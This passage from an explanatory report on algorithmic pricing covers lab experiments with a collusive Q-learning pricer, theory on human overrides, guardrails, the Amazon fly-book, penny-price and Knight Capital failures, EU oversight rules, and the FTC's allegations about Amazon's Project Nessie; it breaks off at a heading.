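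The experiment paired 300 participants as rival sellers competing for 60 simulated buyers, who would pay up to 4 and always bought from the cheaper seller. Sellers had no costs and had to set whole-number prices, so any price up to 2 is competitive. Each participant played five games, usually against different opponents, and each game had a 95% chance of continuing after every round.

A third of the participants set prices by hand throughout. Another third could delegate all their pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, with no way to intervene until the game ended. The rest could ask for the algorithm's recommendations and override them in any round.

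The algorithm was a Q-learner that had trained against other algorithms, and the researchers froze it so that it no longer learned. It charges 4 if both sellers charged 4 in the last round or both charged 1, and otherwise it charges 1. If a rival undercuts it once, it charges 1 in the next round, and if the rival also charges 1 in that round, both can then return to 4. Two sellers who both leave their pricing to this algorithm charge 4 forever. Participants practised against it and saw figures on its past profits.

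As expected, more people chose to use the algorithm when they could override it (82% on average) than when they had to give up control (53%). Use declined over the five games in both versions of the experiment. The table shows the average market price, meaning the lower of the two sellers' prices.

| What participants could do | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| Set prices by hand only | 2.5 | 3.1 |
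| Hand over pricing completely | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Get recommendations and override them | 2.1 | 2.2 |

People without an algorithm gradually learned to keep prices high. By the fifth game, giving people access to an algorithm that was very good at colluding had made the market more competitive, and prices were lowest where people could override it.

With full delegation, problems arose when only one seller used the algorithm, as happened in about half of the markets. In 35% of these mixed markets, the seller who priced by hand repeated a two-round cycle, charging 3 while the algorithm charged 4, then charging 1 when the algorithm did too. This earned the seller 180 in one round and 30 in the next, an average of 105, compared with the 120 per round they would have earned by always charging 4.

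The cycle was even worse for the seller using the algorithm, who earned about 21 a round, compared with about 90 in the other mixed markets. Many of these sellers presumably decided not to use the algorithm again. Normann and colleagues think the undercutters had seen enough of the algorithm to know that going along with it paid better, but undercut it anyway because they wanted to beat their opponents, even at a cost to themselves.

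A manager whose bonus depends on profit may be less willing to give up profit for the pleasure of undercutting a rival. But many firms judge managers partly on market share, which undercutting increases substantially.

Participants who could override the algorithm often did so when it hurt them most. When it recommended a price of 4, between 50% and 79% of participants followed the advice, depending on the game, and the rest charged 2.21 less on average. These lower prices set off a round of low pricing in which the algorithm recommended 1. Between 32% and 43% of participants then charged more than that, often hoping to raise prices again.

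Those higher prices prolonged the price war. The algorithm recommended 4 again only after both sellers had charged 1 in the same round, so a participant who charged 3 to end the war triggered another recommendation of 1. A low-price phase should have lasted about one round, but it lasted 1.9 rounds on average, or 3.1 if only one seller was using the algorithm. The first such phase in a game could last as long as 21 rounds.

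The result depends heavily on this pricing rule. Another algorithm might have followed a price increase made as a peace offer, and the same overrides would then have helped to raise prices. A learning algorithm might also have learned how people behave and adjusted, which a model that has stopped learning can't do. The experiment still shows that software which colludes perfectly with a copy of itself can fail badly when people are allowed to override it.

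### Markets with fixed numbers of people and algorithms

An earlier experiment used the same market and algorithm, but participants could not choose who used it. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, varied the number of people and algorithms in markets with two or three sellers. The 313 participants knew which sellers used an algorithm but not how it worked. Some made no decisions and received the algorithm's profits, so that lowering those profits also lowered a person's earnings.

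| Sellers in the market | Average market price |
|---|---|
| Two people | 2.48 |
| One person, one algorithm | 2.61 |
| Two algorithms | 3.97 |
| Three people | 1.86 |
| Two people, one algorithm | 1.32 |
| One person, two algorithms | 2.48 |
| Three algorithms | 2.26 |

In markets with two sellers, one human seller was enough to prevent near-monopoly prices. But replacing one of two human sellers with an algorithm made no clear difference to prices. Similarly, margins at German petrol stations didn't rise when only one of two competitors had the software.

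Replacing one of three human sellers with an algorithm seems to have lowered prices, though the difference is only weakly significant. After an undercut, the price could return to 4 only if both people charged 1 in the same round as the algorithm, and most pairs never managed this. With two algorithms and one person, that person could restore high prices alone, and prices were higher than with one algorithm.

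These averages include people who were still learning the game. By the third and last game, three people charged 2.40 on average, about the same as three algorithms. The figure for three algorithms is an average over 1,000 training runs, but for the markets with people, Werner selected one unusually good algorithm after ten million simulations for each market size. Werner looked for an algorithm that earned high profits, was hard to exploit and could recover from an undercut. A firm that deployed the first algorithm it trained would probably do worse.

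In the last game, an estimated 61% of the people facing a single algorithm matched its price of 4. About 29% ran the undercutting cycle, and 10% always charged 1. When people faced two algorithms, 48% charged the high price, even though the cycle would have earned them more. Three sellers who all charge 4 earn 80 each. A person who undercuts at 3 earns 180, then 20 in the round at 1, for an average of 100.

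This was a flaw in the algorithm's rule, and Werner checked whether fixing it would raise prices. In additional sessions, participants faced pairs of algorithms with longer, more complicated punishments that nobody could exploit. Market prices were lower than before, apparently because participants couldn't work out the algorithms' rules, which keep prices high only if rivals understand them.

### How many people it takes

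In *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025) derive how high prices can stay when some sellers abandon their AI agents and go back to setting prices by hand. In their model, buyers always choose the cheapest seller and will pay up to 1, sellers have no costs, and the competitive price is close to 0.

The AI agents start out with strategies that no seller can gain by abandoning. Collina and colleagues assume that the person keeps average regret, or missed profit per round, close to zero. If there are N sellers and the one who switches had been earning no more than the median, the price can stay as high as about

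(1 + ln N) ÷ N

and in large markets it can't exceed some fixed multiple of this. The formula gives 0.85 for two sellers, 0.33 for ten and 0.06 for a hundred.

Suppose ten agents share a market at a price of 1, so each earns about 0.1 a round. The arrangement lasts only if no seller can earn more by leaving it, so the other nine must respond to a departure with prices so low that the seller who left can't earn much more than 0.1. When a person leaves anyway, buyers get those low prices. The more sellers share the market, the less each earns from staying, and the lower the threatened prices have to be.

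Each additional person who prices by hand sharply lowers the limit on how high the price can stay. With M such people, the price can't stay above about M ÷ e^(M−1), whatever the other sellers do and however many algorithms are in the market. That limit is 0.74 for two people, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

The result for only one person switching has two exceptions. The price can stay close to 1 if that person had been the highest earner, because the agents may have kept the other sellers in line with threats that never applied to the top one. The price can also stay close to 1 if the agents detect the switch and change their strategies in response, because they then no longer have to carry out a threat designed to stop anyone from leaving. The reassuring result for one person therefore fits frozen models better than learning pricing algorithms, which can adapt. With two or more people,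 the limit holds for both frozen models and learning algorithms.

The assumption about regret is harder to accept. In Werner's two-seller market, a person who charges 4 along with the algorithm earns 120 in a round where charging 3 would have earned 180. That counts as a regret of 60 in every round, although no strategy would have earned more over the whole game. A person who runs the undercutting cycle earns only 105 but has no regret, because each price is the best reply to the algorithm's price in that round.

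The theory therefore describes the undercutters well, but most of Werner's participants who faced a single algorithm did not undercut. A thoughtful manager who sees that high prices are profitable in the long run may not lower them.

### Profit or lower prices

None of the people in these studies had the job of protecting buyers. Zalando's category managers are there to increase profit, and the company judges their overrides by that standard. Expected profit can also determine whether a person sets the price at all. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023), in *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, built a model of how salespeople price quotes for business customers. In a field experiment, salespeople who received the model's price recommendations earned 11% more profit on those quotes. Further analysis suggested that letting the model set the price would earn more in most cases,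 but that salespeople do better on unusual or complex quotes. The researchers therefore propose a program that predicts whether the model or the salesperson would earn more from each quote, and lets that one set the price.

Guardrails usually serve the firm too. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) analyses a manager who follows the software unless its price is above a cap. In the paper's example, the software at a petrol station recommends $5.10 a gallon. The manager knows that the station around the corner charges $4.80, sets a cap of $5.00, and charges that.

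The value of a price cap can be measured by how much closer it brings the firm to its best decision. If the software keeps improving as it gets more data, a cap based on experience eventually adds nothing. It can still help if the software ignores rivals, assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from faulty data. For instance, when a rival charges close to the competitive price, a rule never to charge more than that rival improves on software that ignores rivals.

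That rule would also help buyers, but only while the competitor's price stays low. In the market that Wu and Zeevi simulated, the competitive price was about 1.56, but if the sellers' software ignored the competitor, both prices could drift up to about 2.08. The rule brings a seller's price back to 1.56 if only that price has drifted, but it changes nothing if both have reached 2.08, because they already match.

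A person who approves prices one at a time can miss the same problem. The rental software in *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits* multiplies the going rate at competing properties by one factor for the property's own reviews and location and another for expected demand that day. With a going rate of €100 and factors of 1.1 and 1.2, it recommends €132. If competitors' prices rise by 10%, the recommendation becomes €145.20. The host compares this with the properties nearby, sees that it is 32% above the going rate, as usual, and approves it.

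The main safeguards affect the firm and its buyers quite differently.

| Safeguard | What it does for the firm | What it does for buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the size of a discount | Prevents sales at too low a price | Keeps prices up |
| Limit on weekly price changes | Contains the damage from a bad forecast | Stops sudden rises but also delays large cuts, and lets a slow rise through |
| Cap at a competitor's price | Avoids losing customers to that competitor | Helps only if the competitor is cheap |
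| Blocking overrides with low expected profit | Avoids costly discounts | Takes those discounts away |
| Fixed cap on the profit margin | May cost it profit | Limits prices even if every competitor charges more |

Only the cap on margins would reliably hold down a price that all the sellers in a market had reached together. It is also the control a firm has the least reason to adopt, and someone would have to set the cap at the right level and raise it when the firm's fixed costs rise.

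Human overrides lowered prices in the delegation experiment, but mainly because people distrusted good advice or wanted to beat an opponent. If everyone had received and followed the recommendations, each seller would have earned 120 a round. In markets where both sellers had chosen to receive recommendations, they earned about 69 on average. A firm that noticed such a gap would train its managers to follow the software, or screen out their least profitable overrides as Zalando did in its first experiment, and buyers would lose the lower prices.

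## Sudden pricing failures and the emergency stop

Even software that doesn't learn can do things its owner never chose. In three well-known failures, simple rules or faulty code raised the price of a biology book above $23 million, sold shops' stock for a penny an item, and left a broker with billions of dollars of unwanted shares. All the owners wanted the software to stop once they understood what it was doing. The cases differ in how long it took someone to notice and how hard the software was to stop.

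### A biology book for $23 million

By 2011, *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on developmental biology, was out of print. According to Michael Eisen's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, a researcher in Eisen's Berkeley laboratory went to buy a copy on Amazon that April. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new ones cost more than $1.7 million each. Eisen watched the page for over a week and worked out how the two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, set their prices.

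Once a day, profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. A full round therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268:

price after n rounds = starting price × 1.268ⁿ

The price peaked on April 18, at $23,698,655.93. Nobody recorded where it started. If it started at $100 and grew by a factor of 1.268 each round, it would have taken ln(236,987) ÷ ln(1.268), or about 52 rounds, to reach the peak. At one round a day, that is about seven and a half weeks. The price would have passed $1,000 on the tenth day and $1 million in the sixth week.

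Each rule makes some sense by itself. The seller profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut the competition. Eisen suspects that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if a customer ordered one, so it needed a markup to cover the cost. Prices rise without limit whenever the product of the two multipliers exceeds 1, but each seller chose only one of them, so someone who checked either rule alone could easily have approved it.

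A maximum price set by either seller would have solved the problem. If profnath had capped its price at $1,000, bordeebook's would have stopped at $1,270.59.

Outsiders who wanted to buy the book noticed the rising price about ten rounds of repricing before the sellers did. On April 19, profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) credits profnath with noticing, while Eisen writes only that somebody did. Changing one price stopped the climb, at least temporarily. But bordeebook's rule was evidently still running, because its new price was 1.270589 times profnath's. If profnath had also left its rule on, the price would have returned to $23 million in about 51 days.

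The delay is easy to explain, since an absurdly high price produces no orders and no complaints. Both sellers were also large, with more than 8,000 and 125,000 customer ratings respectively in the previous year, so they were unlikely to notice that one obscure book wasn't selling.

### An hour of one-penny prices

Sellers hear about an absurdly low price much sooner, because customers rush to buy. On 12 December 2014, thousands of products on Amazon's British site went on sale for a penny. The sellers all used RepricerExpress, a tool that automatically adjusts prices to keep them competitive. Smith (2014), in *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell*, attributes the prices to a self-reinforcing loop in the tool. The toolmaker's website had advertised it as "risk free and safe in every way", according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch*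 (2014).

The compounding that drove up the price of the fly book can also drive prices down. If two sellers each set their price 10% below the other's, a £20 video game falls to a penny after about 72 price cuts. The loop in RepricerExpress may have worked differently, but software that can change prices every few seconds could make 72 cuts in minutes.

Shoppers spotted the prices and posted about them on Twitter. EcommerceBytes' *Amazon Sellers Forced to Honor Penny Sales after Repricing Glitch* reports that many sellers found out from the flood of orders. The problem began at about 7pm and the supplier had a fix by 8pm, according to ChannelX (2014), but some sellers had made hundreds of sales by then.

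After the tool was fixed, restoring the old prices took a few more hours, according to a statement from the supplier quoted by Bold (2014). Amazon told reporters that it had cancelled the "vast majority" of orders, according to Engadget's *Amazon UK glitch sells thousands of products for a penny* (2014), but it could do nothing about parcels that had already left. The owner of one video game shop told Channel 4 News that Amazon had shipped goods worth £10,990.78.

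Smith puts the losses at up to $30,000 for some businesses, while one merchant told EcommerceBytes that £100,000 of stock had gone within two hours. The larger figure probably includes orders that Amazon later cancelled.

Either of the two booksellers could have stopped their price spiral alone, but the businesses using RepricerExpress needed the supplier to fix the fault and Amazon to cancel the orders. Shared pricing software carries this risk even when it doesn't affect competition, because one fault reaches all the supplier's customers at the same time.

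A minimum price set at cost would have protected a seller only if the tool enforced it. A limit stored inside the pricing software can fail with the rest of it, so it is safer to have a separate system check prices before they go live. The seller's shop system could do this, or the marketplace could refuse any price below a floor the seller has registered.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

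Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The system that failed on 1 August 2012 was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It did not set prices, but it traded so much that morning that it moved them. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US securities regulator, the SEC, traces the failure back nine years. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

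In 2003, Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers. The function relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and never tested Power Peg again. In July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

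The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server on 1 August, they activated the old function. It no longer had a working counter, so it kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' requests.

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and having sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. The firm eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each of the 45 minutes.

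Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30am. From 8:01am, one of its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Staff didn't usually read these messages when they arrived, because Knight had never intended them as alerts.

At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and exceeding it did not stop the router. At that morning's average pace, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second.

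Stopping the router took Knight 45 minutes. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router continued to trade. At one point they suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made the problem worse because it left the old Power Peg code active on all eight servers.

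Knight did have a price limit, which blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the best price available when the customer's order came in. But the limit didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as the 212 had. Where it applied, it would have let through any number of mistaken orders at prices that had moved by less than 9.5%.

The SEC names some cheap measures that could have prevented the episode, such as having a second technician check the installation or treating the emails as alerts. Knight could also have learned from an earlier mistake. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used test data to generate real price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't examine how its other software might send bad orders. It later agreed to pay a $12 million penalty for the 2012 failure (SEC, 2013).

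### What the EU requires of trading algorithms

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires EU investment firms that trade by algorithm to maintain many of the controls that Knight lacked. It applies whether the algorithm learns or follows fixed rules.

| Control | What the firm must do | What it might have changed at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test new algorithms and major updates outside the live system, and have a designated person authorise each launch | A check before launch could have found the missed server |
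| Controlled deployment | Set advance limits on the number of products traded, the price, value and number of orders, the positions and the number of trading venues | The new code might have started with a few stocks |
| Checks on orders | Block orders outside set price limits, and switch off a strategy after a set number of repeated executions | The router might have stopped long before 4 million trades |
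| Real-time alerts | Alert staff within five seconds of an unexpected event | Staff would not have had to know the account's limit from memory |
| Kill function | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once | Knight could have cancelled waiting orders, but not completed trades |
| Yearly review | Reassess the algorithms and controls, stress-test them, and fix any weaknesses | Reviewers might have asked why unused code was still on the servers |

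The automatic switch-off is probably the most valuable of these for a fault like Knight's. Losses averaged about $170,000 a second. At that average rate, Knight would have lost $850,000 before an alert arrived five seconds in, and more while staff read it, believed it and acted. After an automatic switch-off, the software stays off until a designated employee turns it back on.

A kill function is useful only if staff know which algorithm to stop, so the regulation requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm behind every order. Knight's staff couldn't quickly work out where the growing position came from, because the account collected trades from several sources. Compliance staff must also be able to reach someone with access to the kill function at all times. The firm must plan how to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and test that plan every year.

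The value of a yearly review depends on the questions people ask. In its regular reviews, Knight's staff listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, but didn't consider what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. The EU rules go further by requiring a stress test with twice the highest volume of trades and messages from the previous six months, though a system can pass this test and still contain a function that nobody remembers.

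The regulation also holds firms fully responsible for software they buy, and requires them to know enough about it to meet their obligations. A shop that bought RepricerExpress had no comparable duty, because the rules cover investment firms, not retailers. Applying all of these rules to small online sellers would be excessive. A person selling second-hand books can't employ an independent risk manager, but could set a maximum price and get an email whenever a price doubles.

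These controls are designed to deal with disorder and market manipulation. They could all miss two algorithms that kept prices a little too high without placing unusual orders or breaching any limits.

### The EU AI Act and pricing

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies beyond financial firms. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the definition of an AI system. The definition covers software that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as decisions or recommendations, and that may adapt after deployment. A learning pricing algorithm seems to fit, but a fixed-rule algorithm that charges a penny less than a competitor probably doesn't, because a person has already worked out how to get from the input to the price.

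However, meeting the definition has few consequences for most pricing software, because the Act's human oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems and few pricing uses are listed as high-risk. The only entry that mentions pricing covers life and health insurance for individuals. Software that prices petrol, clothes, hotel rooms or books isn't high-risk merely because it sets prices.

The duties for high-risk systems resemble those for trading algorithms. The *Article 14* text on the European Commission's website requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can monitor them, notice anomalies, override their output and halt them with a stop button or something similar. The systems must also help people stay aware that they may rely on the output too readily, as the hotel managers who mostly copied their software's prices may have done.

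Companies that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. If a company has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

The Act requires suppliers of systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased output shapes the data it learns from next. Suppose a health insurer's software overestimates the medical costs of people in one town and raises their premiums. Healthy customers leave first, because an expensive policy is worth least to them. The average cost of the remaining customers rises, and when the software learns from the new data, its original overestimate appears correct. Someone who checked only whether the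 forecasts matched the claims would conclude that the software was improving.

A high-risk system also needs an assessment before launch, which suppliers of insurance pricing software carry out themselves, and another after any substantial modification. Changes that result from learning don't count as a substantial modification if the supplier determined them in advance and described them in the original documentation. This exemption is reasonable for software whose learning stays within known bounds, but a Q-learner's settings don't reveal which prices it will settle on. Its supplier could promise only that prices would stay within a certain range. That promise would mean little unless the range were narrow, in which case the supplier would in effect have added a guardrail.

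None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July moved the date for the listed uses to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026). Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a private company's system in use by then falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. An insurer could therefore launch a learning algorithm in November 2027 and stay exempt for years. Ordinary learning changes the prices and the numbers inside the software but probably not its design, although a regulator might argue otherwise.

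Even if more pricing software counted as high-risk, the Act might do little about high prices, because the purpose of its human oversight is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. An insurance premium that sick people cannot afford might count as a harm to these, but an extra four cents on a litre of petrol almost certainly would not.

### A rise too slow to set off an alarm

Many firms, including Zalando, limit how much a price can change in a week. Suppose a shop blocks any weekly rise of more than 5%, and its software raises a price by 0.5% every week. The limit never triggers, but after a year the price is about 30% higher (1.005⁵² ≈ 1.30).

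The table compares this guardrail with one that measures the rise since launch. None of these price rises would trigger the weekly limit.

| Weekly rise | Price after a year, starting at 100 | First week more than 10% above the launch price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 105 | 96 |
| 0.5% | 130 | 20 |
| 1% | 168 | 10 |
| 4.9% | 1,203 | 2 |

A 30% price rise is enough to do serious harm. In Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, the monopoly price is about 31% above the competitive price. Software that raised its price by 0.5% a week would go from the competitive price to the monopoly price in about 55 weeks without setting off the alarm.

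The rise at German petrol stations was even slower. The estimated increase of 4 cents a litre in markets where both stations adopted the software averages about a twentieth of a cent a week over 18 months. No sensible limit on individual price changes would have blocked it.

Measuring from a fixed starting point works better, but only if nobody resets it. If staff reset it every three months, a price that rises by 0.5% a week gains only 6.7% before each reset, so the 10% alarm never goes off. The EU trading rules require price limits over a period as well as for each order, and a limit over a period has the same weakness if the period is too short.

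A fixed reference price also causes false alarms. If a shop's supplier raises its charges by 15%, the shop may have to raise its own price by more than 10%, and staff who often see false alarms like this will learn to dismiss them. An alarm on the profit margin avoids this problem if the firm tracks its costs properly. Neither alarm helps if the price was already too high at launch, which could happen if the software's settings came from a market where sellers were keeping prices high.

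A price half a percent higher than last week's would also not produce the signals that exposed the three sudden failures. People would not photograph it and send it to friends, bargain hunters would not arrive, and losses would not accumulate.

Even if somebody notices and presses the stop button, a shop that wants to keep selling still needs a price, whereas a trading firm can cancel its waiting orders and offer nothing. The AI Act requires a high-risk system to halt "in a safe state", but it isn't obvious what that would be for a price. If the software stops making changes, customers keep paying the last price it set. Going back a week lowers the price by only 0.5%. If a firm keeps its records for six months, the minimum the Act sets for high-risk systems' logs, the oldest price on file is still about 14% above the launch price.

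A person therefore has to choose a new price to undo the rise, using older records or an estimate of what the product would cost in a competitive market. That is much harder than seeing that $23 million is the wrong price for a book about flies. Undoing the rise also costs the firm money, whereas stopping the earlier failures saved money. A firm that can switch its software off may do so only when that suits its business, as Amazon did with an algorithm called Project Nessie.

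## Amazon's Project Nessie, switched on and off

Project Nessie was a pricing algorithm that Amazon ran, with interruptions, until 2019. It set prices for goods that Amazon sells itself, not those that independent merchants sell on its site. In September 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, and 17 states sued Amazon over a range of practices, including Nessie. Most public information about the tool comes from 17 paragraphs of the FTC's *Complaint* (2023).

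These paragraphs are allegations. They quote Amazon's internal documents, but the FTC selected the quotations, and the case hasn't gone to trial.

### How Nessie allegedly raised prices

According to the FTC, Amazon's usual rule was never to change a price first. Its software copied other stores' price changes to the penny, up or down, so a store gained little by discounting. Amazon (2023) replies in its motion to dismiss that matching a competitor's discount is itself discounting, which competition law encourages.

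A pricing rule that only copies competitors' prices can raise a price only after a competitor does. In the early 2010s, Amazon allegedly began testing whether other stores' software was following its prices and found that "in many cases competitors match us at the higher price."

Nessie applied this finding by predicting, for a given product, how likely the store or stores with the lowest price were to follow an increase by Amazon. Amazon then raised its price on the products where other stores were most likely to follow, and kept the higher price if they did.

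Other stores often took a while to follow, and until they did, Amazon was more expensive. The FTC alleges that Amazon considered this risk worthwhile if others followed at least 20% of the time. The strategy could be profitable even if four in five increases failed, because a successful increase can last longer than a failed one.

Suppose Amazon buys a toaster for $15 and sells 100 a day at $20, the same price as its rival, for a daily profit of $500. It then raises the price to $22. While the rival stays at $20, Amazon sells 60 a day and earns $420, which is $80 less than before the increase. Once the rival follows, Amazon sells 95 a day and earns $665, which is $165 more than before the increase.

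If Amazon tries this on five such products and waits a week for each, the waiting costs 5 × 7 × $80, or $2,800. If one rival in five follows, that product earns the money back in 17 days. In general, the increases pay off when

follow rate × daily gain × days the new price lasts > daily loss × days of waiting

If the new price lasted 100 days in this example, a follow rate of about 3.4% would be enough.

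The FTC cites Amazon's own estimates that Nessie added $363 million to its profit in 2015, even though the higher prices reduced sales revenue. The estimates for 2016 to 2018 total more than $1 billion, including $334 million in 2018, of which nearly $57 million came from books.

In April 2018, customers bought more than 8 million items at prices set by Nessie and paid almost $194 million for them. If Nessie ran for ten months that year and April was typical, the added profit was about 17 cents of every dollar customers spent on those items. This rough estimate leaves out what people overpaid at other stores that followed Amazon's price increases.

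### Amazon's explanation

Tim Doyle, an Amazon spokesman, told Fortune (2023) that the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" Nessie, an old tool that Amazon used for a few years on some products to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. According to MarketBeat, Amazon said in a court filing that Nessie matched the second-lowest competitor instead of the lowest. Amazon also told the court that it discontinued Nessie in 2019 (Lincoln Daily News, *Amazon asks judge to dismiss FTC lawsuit, says no consumer harm shown*).

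Both accounts could describe the same price change. Suppose two rivals charge $20 and $22 for the toaster. If Amazon matches the second-lowest price, its price rises from $20 to $22. If the cheaper rival's software then matches Amazon's price, all three sellers charge $22.

The accounts differ on which products Amazon chose, and why. If Nessie was meant to prevent unsustainable prices, it should mostly have covered products selling at or near a loss. The FTC alleges that Amazon used it on products it was already selling at a profit. Amazon's records of what each product earned before Nessie raised its price would largely settle this.

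### Who controlled what

People decided which products Nessie covered and when it ran, and the complaint does not describe it as changing its own goals or rules. Its predictions may have improved as results came in, which would make it a learning pricing algorithm in a limited sense, but the FTC does not allege that they did. If the allegations are right, the operating gap was small, because Amazon wanted higher prices and got them.

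The gap was probably wider at the other stores. A store that sets its software to match Amazon presumably wants to avoid losing customers, and may not realise that this also lets Amazon raise prices. Like the managers in Harrington's story, the store's owner would see profits go up and have no reason to investigate.

Such a store could have used a guardrail that let its software follow Amazon's price cuts but required a person to approve any increase. If the store had the lowest price and refused to follow Amazon's increase, that increase would have failed, benefiting Amazon's customers as well as the store's. But the store would have given up profit to protect them.

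Nessie depended on rivals with simple rules, such as software that matches Amazon's prices and so raises them when Amazon does. In simulations by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, most Q-learners responded to a forced price rise by cutting their own prices.

### Timing as a commercial decision

Amazon normally ran Nessie around the clock. The table shows when people allegedly switched it on or off. The complaint gives the launch year as 2014 in one paragraph and 2015 in another.

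| Date | What Amazon allegedly did | Alleged reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prime Day (Amazon's annual sale) and the winter holidays | Paused Nessie | "increased media focus and customer traffic" |
| January 2017 | Restarted it on twice as many products as before the holidays | To recover profit lost during the pause |
| 2017 | Widened its use | To help close a projected $450 million shortfall in operating profit |
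| 2019 | Paused it again | Scrutiny from regulators, including the FTC's investigation |
| 2020 and 2021 | Considered experiments to make it more effective | To prepare for a possible restart |
| January 2022 | A senior executive, Doug Herrington, asked about turning it on again | Inflation threatened profits |

The FTC alleges that Amazon switched Nessie on and off at least eight times between 2015 and 2019. Unlike Knight Capital's engineers, Amazon's staff could evidently stop their software whenever they wanted. A kill function protects a firm from software that does something the firm doesn't want, but by the FTC's account, Nessie only did what Amazon wanted.

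The holiday pauses have a partly innocent explanation. When more people are shopping and comparing prices, a retailer loses more sales by charging more than a rival, so any retailer might avoid experiments in those weeks. That would explain the words "customer traffic" but not "media focus", which supports the FTC's view that Amazon was trying to avoid attention.

Pausing Nessie doesn't necessarily reduce the harm over a year. If Amazon stopped using it for two months and then applied it to twice as many products for the next two, the time spent at raised prices, added up across all products, would be the same as if Amazon had never stopped.

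The timing also affects what an outsider can find out. An authority that checked prices on Prime Day would have seen the market with Nessie off. Amazon allegedly rotated the products Nessie covered as well, so someone tracking the same 50 products all year might have found a few temporary increases and no pattern. A useful check would have to cover many products on dates the firm doesn't know in advance.

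### Four meanings of "off"

Amazon says it discontinued Nessie, while the FTC says Amazon paused it. Switching off a pricing algorithm can mean at least four things, which differ in what remains afterward.

| Meaning of "off" | What stops | What the firm still has | What may remain at rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | New increases by the software | The software, its data and people who can restart it | Prices that have already gone up |
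| Returning to an older rule | Increases that the firm starts | The same, with the older rule setting prices | The same prices, which the older rule may help to sustain |
| Deleting the model | Use of that model's predictions | Price records, and staff who know that rivals follow | Higher prices and anything their software has learned |
| Being barred from restarting | Any legal use of the practice | Possibly the software itself | Higher prices and anything their software has learned |

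When Amazon paused Nessie, the prices the algorithm had already raised may have come down, or they may have stayed up while Amazon missed several weeks of new increases. The complaint doesn't specify which. Amazon wanted to make up for lost profit, which suggests that the pauses were expensive.

Suppose Nessie has raised the price of a toaster from $20 to $22 and a rival has followed. Amazon then switches Nessie off and goes back to matching the lowest price at other stores, which is now $22. The rival matches Amazon's price, so the toaster stays at $22 even with Nessie off.

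A third store could end this by charging $20, because the others would copy its price. But they would do so almost immediately, so the store would win few extra customers and has little reason to try.

Amazon could have lowered the price on its own. Neither seller's matching rule used past prices, so if Amazon had charged $20 until the rival copied it, both would have stayed at $20. Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners, by contrast, returned to high prices after a forced cut.

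The repeated pauses could show how long such increases last. The researchers who studied German petrol stations had to guess which stations used pricing software, and they observed no shutdowns, but Amazon should know exactly when Nessie covered each product. Holiday pauses are hard to interpret because many prices fall then anyway. A product that left the rotation at another time, such as March, would allow a cleaner comparison.

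Deleting the model prevents an accidental restart like the one at Knight Capital, but it doesn't erase what people know. Amazon allegedly ran tests and found that rivals followed its prices, and with its old price records it could probably build a replacement fairly quickly.

Deletion also doesn't affect what rivals' software has learned. In the toaster example, the rival might lose only 5% of its sales after raising its price by 10%, because Amazon had become more expensive too. Software that ignores competitors would misread this small loss, as it did in Wu and Zeevi's simulations. It could then keep recommending high prices until it tried lower ones or somebody retrained it on data that included Amazon's prices.

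The FTC wants the court to permanently bar Amazon from resuming the conduct, or doing anything else with the same or a similar purpose and effect. That would also cover a rebuilt model, or employees doing the same job with a spreadsheet. The ban would be difficult to enforce because shoppers can't tell a forbidden price increase from any other, so someone would need access to Amazon's reasons for raising a price.

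Amazon's word "discontinued" could have any of the first three meanings. If Herrington did ask in 2022 about turning on "our old friend Nessie", at least one senior executive thought a restart was still possible more than two years after the tool stopped.

### What the court has decided

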